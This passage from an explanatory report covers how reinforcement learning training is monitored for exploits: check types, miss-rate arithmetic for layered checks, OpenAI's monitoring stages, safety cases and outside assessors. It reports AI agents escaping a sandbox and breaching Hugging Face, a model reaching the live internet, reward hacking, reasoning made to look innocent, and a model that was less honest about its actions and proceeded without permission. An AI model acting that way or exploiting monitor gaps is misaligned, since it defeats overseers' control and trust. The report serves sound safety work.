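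| Activation classifiers | Patterns inside the policy or the reward model | Labelled examples and access to the activations | New kinds of exploit |
| Language model monitors | A reading of the answer, and sometimes the reasoning and actions, for a specific fault | Running a second, often larger, model | Answers that mislead language models generally |

Held-out tests are the strongest check on code because they provide information that a reader of the code lacks, and a computer can run them on every answer. They are of little use for advice or essays. It is also easier to write tests for failures that have already occurred than to anticipate new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to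 write new evaluations.

Human checks are slow and can be unreliable. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted nearly half of the trained policy's incorrect programs, and at their pace, checking 300 programs would take about 46 hours. People are more useful for noticing a kind of problem that nobody has looked for, as OpenAI's expert testers partly did.

Classifiers and monitors need little enough computation to check all of a policy's output. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

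Developers often save money by running an expensive check only on what a cheap one has flagged. This reduces false alarms but misses more exploits. If a classifier misses 10 percent of exploits and a reviewer misses 10 percent of those it receives, 19 percent get through, compared with 1 percent if both had examined everything and their errors were independent. The first check therefore has to catch nearly every exploit, even if many of its alarms are false.

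### OpenAI's practice in late 2026

OpenAI monitors all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs in several stages. Activation classifiers inspect every token that a model produces. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, investigative agents can read the full record, and serious cases go to people.

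OpenAI expanded the system after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wong and colleagues mention unchecked reward hacking as one suggested explanation for the incident. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

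A replay of a known incident is an easy test for a system built in response to it. A new incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both cases involved security breaches, so they don't show how well such a system would catch flattery or padding.

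On September 29, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for showing, before and during a run, that the training is safe. According to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends having AI agents and people clean the training data so that developers avoid rewarding exploits. It also recommends tuning graders, the models that supply the reward, to penalise attempts to game a task. Live monitoring should catch as many problems as possible, and a priority alert should be able to pause a run automatically. IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run.

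The guidelines also advise against letting graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the reward never depends directly on the reasoning, the policy has less incentive to make it look innocent, and monitors can use it as separate evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes, however, that graders did see the reasoning in some training of recent OpenAI models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it, because Drori and colleagues (2026), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that supervising only a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less revealing.

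OpenAI says it is working towards the safety cases, so the guidelines are partly plans. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that each stage from training to release required a safety review, with several layers of protection so that less depended on any one of them. How well the layers protect depends on how much their failures overlap, which is ρ in the two-check calculation.

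OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on internal alignment tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had released the model despite its testers' doubts.

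OpenAI has also started bringing in outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to material such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training.
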